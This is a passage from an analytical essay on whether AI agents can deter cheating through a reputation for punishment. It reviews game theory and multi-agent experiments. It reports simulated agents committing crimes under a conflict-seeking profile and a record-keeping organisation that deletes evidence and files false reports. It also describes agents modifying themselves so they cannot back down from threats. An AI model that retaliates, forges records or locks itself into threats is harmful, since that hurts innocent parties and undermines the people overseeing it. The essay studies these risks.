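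Copies of an agent create the opposite problem, because they may all share one reputation. Suppose a hundred companies each run a copy of the purchasing agent with the same instructions, and each copy deals with 100 of the 10,000 suppliers. If suppliers treat one copy's behaviour as evidence about all of them, a single punishment still saves $100 in total, but the company that pays $50 for it saves only $1, so each company would prefer another company's copy to do the punishing.

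Observers would also have to decide whether the copies are really alike. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town where ten AI agents could work, vote, steal from one another and start fights. All ten ran on the same Grok model but had different written profiles. One agent, Anchor, was instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", and it committed 90 per cent of the crimes in one study and 86 per cent in another. An observer who expected the other nine to behave like Anchor because they shared its model would have been badly wrong.

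A reputation for punishing may also fail to carry over from one version of an AI agent to the next. In the experiments by Renshon and colleagues, people expected a country to keep much of its reputation after a change of leader. An AI agent can keep its name and owner while an update replaces the model, its instructions or both, so observers have less reason to expect the same behavior. Its owner therefore has less reason to accept losses to build a reputation shortly before an update, unless observers will be able to see that the new version keeps the old policy.

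### Punishment by the whole population

In a large population, a victim may never meet the cheat again, so other agents would have to punish the cheat on the victim's behalf. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community of self-interested agents can sustain cooperation this way even if each agent knows only what has happened to itself. Each agent cooperates until another cheats it, then cheats everyone it meets. Cheating spreads through the community and eventually reaches the agent that started it, so agents that care enough about the future don't cheat first.

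Most of this punishment falls on agents that have cheated nobody, and an accident can trigger it as easily as a real offence. If 1,000 agents pair off at random in each round, the number of punishers can at most double every round, so one error could spread punishment to everyone in as few as ten rounds. For agents that trade automatically, ten rounds might take seconds. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, found a version of contagious punishment that eventually ends and lets cooperation restart, so a small rate of error does little harm.

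A few players who always cheat do much more damage. Wolitzky describes his own work with Takuo Sugaya, in which each player has a small, fixed chance of being such a cheat. If players can't recognise one another, cooperation almost disappears once the population is large enough, however patient the rest are. It also disappears among players who do recognise one another if any two of them meet too rarely. The small chance of meeting a committed cheat makes reputation useless here, whereas in the chain-store model reputation depended on a small chance that the defender was committed to fighting.

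Gossip can solve this problem. If partners tell each other what they think of every other player, everyone can punish the cheats and cooperate with the rest. AI agents could exchange these opinions with very little effort.

Gossip that leaves out the reason for a punishment can make it look like aggression. Suppose a seller cheats a buyer, and a second buyer punishes the seller by refusing to trade with it. Another trader hears only about the refusal. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) sets out several rules this trader might apply. Under *image scoring*, any refusal to cooperate is bad, so the trader will shun the second buyer, and whoever hears about that may shun the trader. Under *simple standing*, a refusal is bad only if the other party was in good standing, so the second buyer keeps its good name if the trader knows about the original cheating.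 *Stern judging* is harsher, because cooperating with a cheat also counts as bad. An agent that punishes under one rule could start an unintended feud if other agents apply a different one.

### Experiments with populations of language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can use records like these. Six models played four games in which each player gains by cheating but all do better if all cooperate. The score is 0 per cent if everyone cheats and 100 per cent if everyone cooperates.

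| Rules of the game | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| Players meet once | 7% |
| The same players meet repeatedly | 59% |
| Partners change, and players see each partner's recent actions | 32% |
| Partners change, and players also see the records of past partners | 23% |
| Players can let a mediator act for them | 70% |
| Players can sign binding contracts | 80% |

Reputation was the least effective of the four remedies. The models did no better with the fuller record in the fourth row, which simple standing requires, and perhaps did slightly worse. They defected against 80 to 100 per cent of partners who had defected in the previous round. Defecting is the only way to punish someone in these games, so an agent that punished a cheat would risk looking like a cheat itself. The models also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no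 record at all, which is hard to explain with any theory of reputation.

In *CoopEval*, punishing usually meant withholding cooperation. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested a punishment that let an agent give up 1 unit of its own payoff to take 3 from another agent. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 traded goods for 200 rounds, while the experimenters gradually added traders programmed always to cheat. Honest agents earned an average of 685 units each in the market with this punishment, compared with 1,209 when they could only talk and 1,556 when they had a mediator.

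Ng and Shen blame free-riding, since each agent would prefer that another pay for the punishment. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a study of similar choices among language models, calls this a second-order dilemma. But free-riding can't be the whole explanation. If it only stopped agents from punishing, they should have done about as well as agents that could only talk, yet the market with punishment was already far behind in the first 50 rounds, before any programmed cheats arrived. The design was also a poor test of reputation, because the programmed cheats could not be deterred by punishment, and targets did not learn who had punished them, which made it hard for an agent to become known for punishing. Each version ran only once.

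Other experiments give mixed results:

- In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), models of several sizes played a game in which people contribute about 12 tokens more by the last round if they can punish each other. The models contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens less. They tended to punish the more generous players, except for one larger model that punished the mean ones. Being punished in one round had almost no bearing on whom they punished in the next, so they showed little sign of revenge.
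- In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), cheats soon took over when the model itself chose how severe the punishments would be. Agents switched to cooperation when the experimenters fixed a high enough penalty.
- In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), the option to punish somewhat increased what groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned over several generations.

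Hyland-Wood and colleagues came closest to separating the effect on the offender from the effect on others. In one study, any agent in the town could report a crime from anywhere, and the offender lost influence if the report was proven. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and sanctioned agents typically committed their next crime one game hour later. Anchor treated being reported as more of the conflict that its profile prescribed. Punishing an agent like this to teach it a lesson would be wasted effort.

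Punishment may have deterred the other nine agents, who committed 28 crimes in the five runs where proof depended on witnesses but only 11 in the five where a signed record could prove any reported crime. An argument from reputation depends on this kind of effect on agents who are not the target of the punishment. But these numbers are small, and the agents in the runs with signed records had also read in their instructions that "a reported crime is always proven", so the warning alone could have made the difference.

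The penalties were also too low. By Hyland-Wood and colleagues' rough calculation, an agent gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. Victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty would have been about 69 points even if every report had been proven. An agent would have had to lose more than about 240 points per proven report for the expected penalty to exceed the gain.

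All of these experiments used models weaker than the best now available, and most gave the agents roles or goals that largely shaped the result. They are better evidence that a reputation for punishing can fail among AI agents than that it must fail.

### Who keeps the record

An agent that reports or punishes offenders may become a target. In the town study that allowed reports from anywhere, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. Wolitzky cites research on eBay in 2006 and 2007 which found that sellers often gave buyers a bad rating shortly after receiving one from them. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from rating buyers, probably for this reason. A reputation for punishing can therefore protect a cheat as well as its victims, because a trader known to retaliate against critics will have a cleaner record than it deserves.

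Whoever keeps the record can do even more harm. In their last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations and let one of them keep the town's only record. They programmed that organisation to cheat by allowing its own agents' crimes, deleting the evidence and filing false reports about the other agents. Its agents committed 71 crimes, and none of the 42 complaints against them succeeded. All 55 false reports succeeded, and each led to an innocent agent being punished.

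When every organisation checked the record for itself, the same tricks produced no crimes and no false convictions. This followed largely from the design, and two of the researchers had designed the underlying system. But the design did not dictate how the agents responded to the dishonest host. They kept filing complaints with the organisation that was cheating them, and none proposed expelling its agents.

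A defender whose reputation depends on a record like this could carry out a threat at a loss to itself and find that nobody hears about it, or that the record describes the punishment as an unprovoked attack. A defender that controls the record could also invent punishments that never happened. Observers who suspect forgery will give less weight to every punishment they read about, including the real ones.

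### When neither side will yield

Unlike its suppliers, the purchasing agent had a reputation to build. If both sides are building one, each has a reason to hold out. Clifton uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one does, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither does, they crash and each gets −10. For AI agents, holding out could mean committing to carry out a threat unless the other gives in. If both agents commit, both threats fail and each agent carries out its own.

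The game has two equilibria in which one side always gives way to the other. If two agents have no way to settle who should give way, each may choose at random instead. When the other holds out with probability *q*, an agent gets −*q* on average by swerving and 1 − 11*q* by holding out. These are equal when *q* is 10 per cent, so both hold out, and crash, 1 per cent of the time.

If holding out also earns an agent a reputation worth *R* in later disputes, whether or not there is a crash, holding out is worth 1 + *R* − 11*q*, and *q* rises to (1 + *R*)/10.

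| Value of the reputation (*R*) | Chance that each side holds out | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 30% | 9% |
| 4 | 50% | 25% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% |

If an agent values its reputation at more than 9, holding out is better whatever the other agent does. An agent that expects thousands of future disputes could easily value its reputation that highly, so the same disputes that made punishment look worthwhile also make a crash more likely. An agent might make this worse by modifying itself, or building a successor, so that it cannot back down. Clifton warns of *commitment races*, in which each side hurries to commit itself this way before the other can.

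Being able to inspect the other agent may help, since an agent that sees the other's commitment in time can avoid making one of its own. But it also makes committing more attractive, because there is little point in making a commitment the other agent can't see. Clifton proposes more careful commitments, in which an agent carries out its threat only if the other refuses a particular compromise. This avoids conflict if both agents have the same compromise in mind, but if they disagree about what is fair, both can sincerely offer a compromise and still end up punishing each other.

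The Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats commitment as a problem for designers and regulators. An agent could use a binding commitment to extort money or to refuse extortion, so a ban on commitments would also remove a defence. The report suggests developers might reduce vengefulness by changing the data or the training process. Clifton had earlier asked whether training AI systems against one another would teach them to punish unfairness even when doing so leaves them worse off, as people do. He also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on permanent punishment for a single offence, and suggests training more forgiving responses. Another option is to build agents that do not carry out threats that have failed.

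### Who bears the punishment

A retributivist would need to know who had done wrong, and punishment aimed at an AI agent may easily reach somebody else. In the town with the dishonest host, an organisation's own software filed false reports in its agents' names, so the organisation deserved the blame. Anchor committed its crimes itself, but it was following a profile that somebody else had written. It is doubtful that a language model can deserve anything. Its owner can deserve punishment, but only for what the owner ordered or carelessly allowed. Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that courts, contracts and regulators can still hold owners to account.

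A new version that has inherited only the offender's name has done nothing to deserve punishment. If it still follows the old policy, there might be a reason to restrict it, but the reason would be prevention rather than retribution. Users deserve punishment even less. If a hospital's scheduling agent cheats in a negotiation and the other side retaliates by cutting off its access to a booking system, most of the harm falls on patients, who didn't choose the agent or anything it did.
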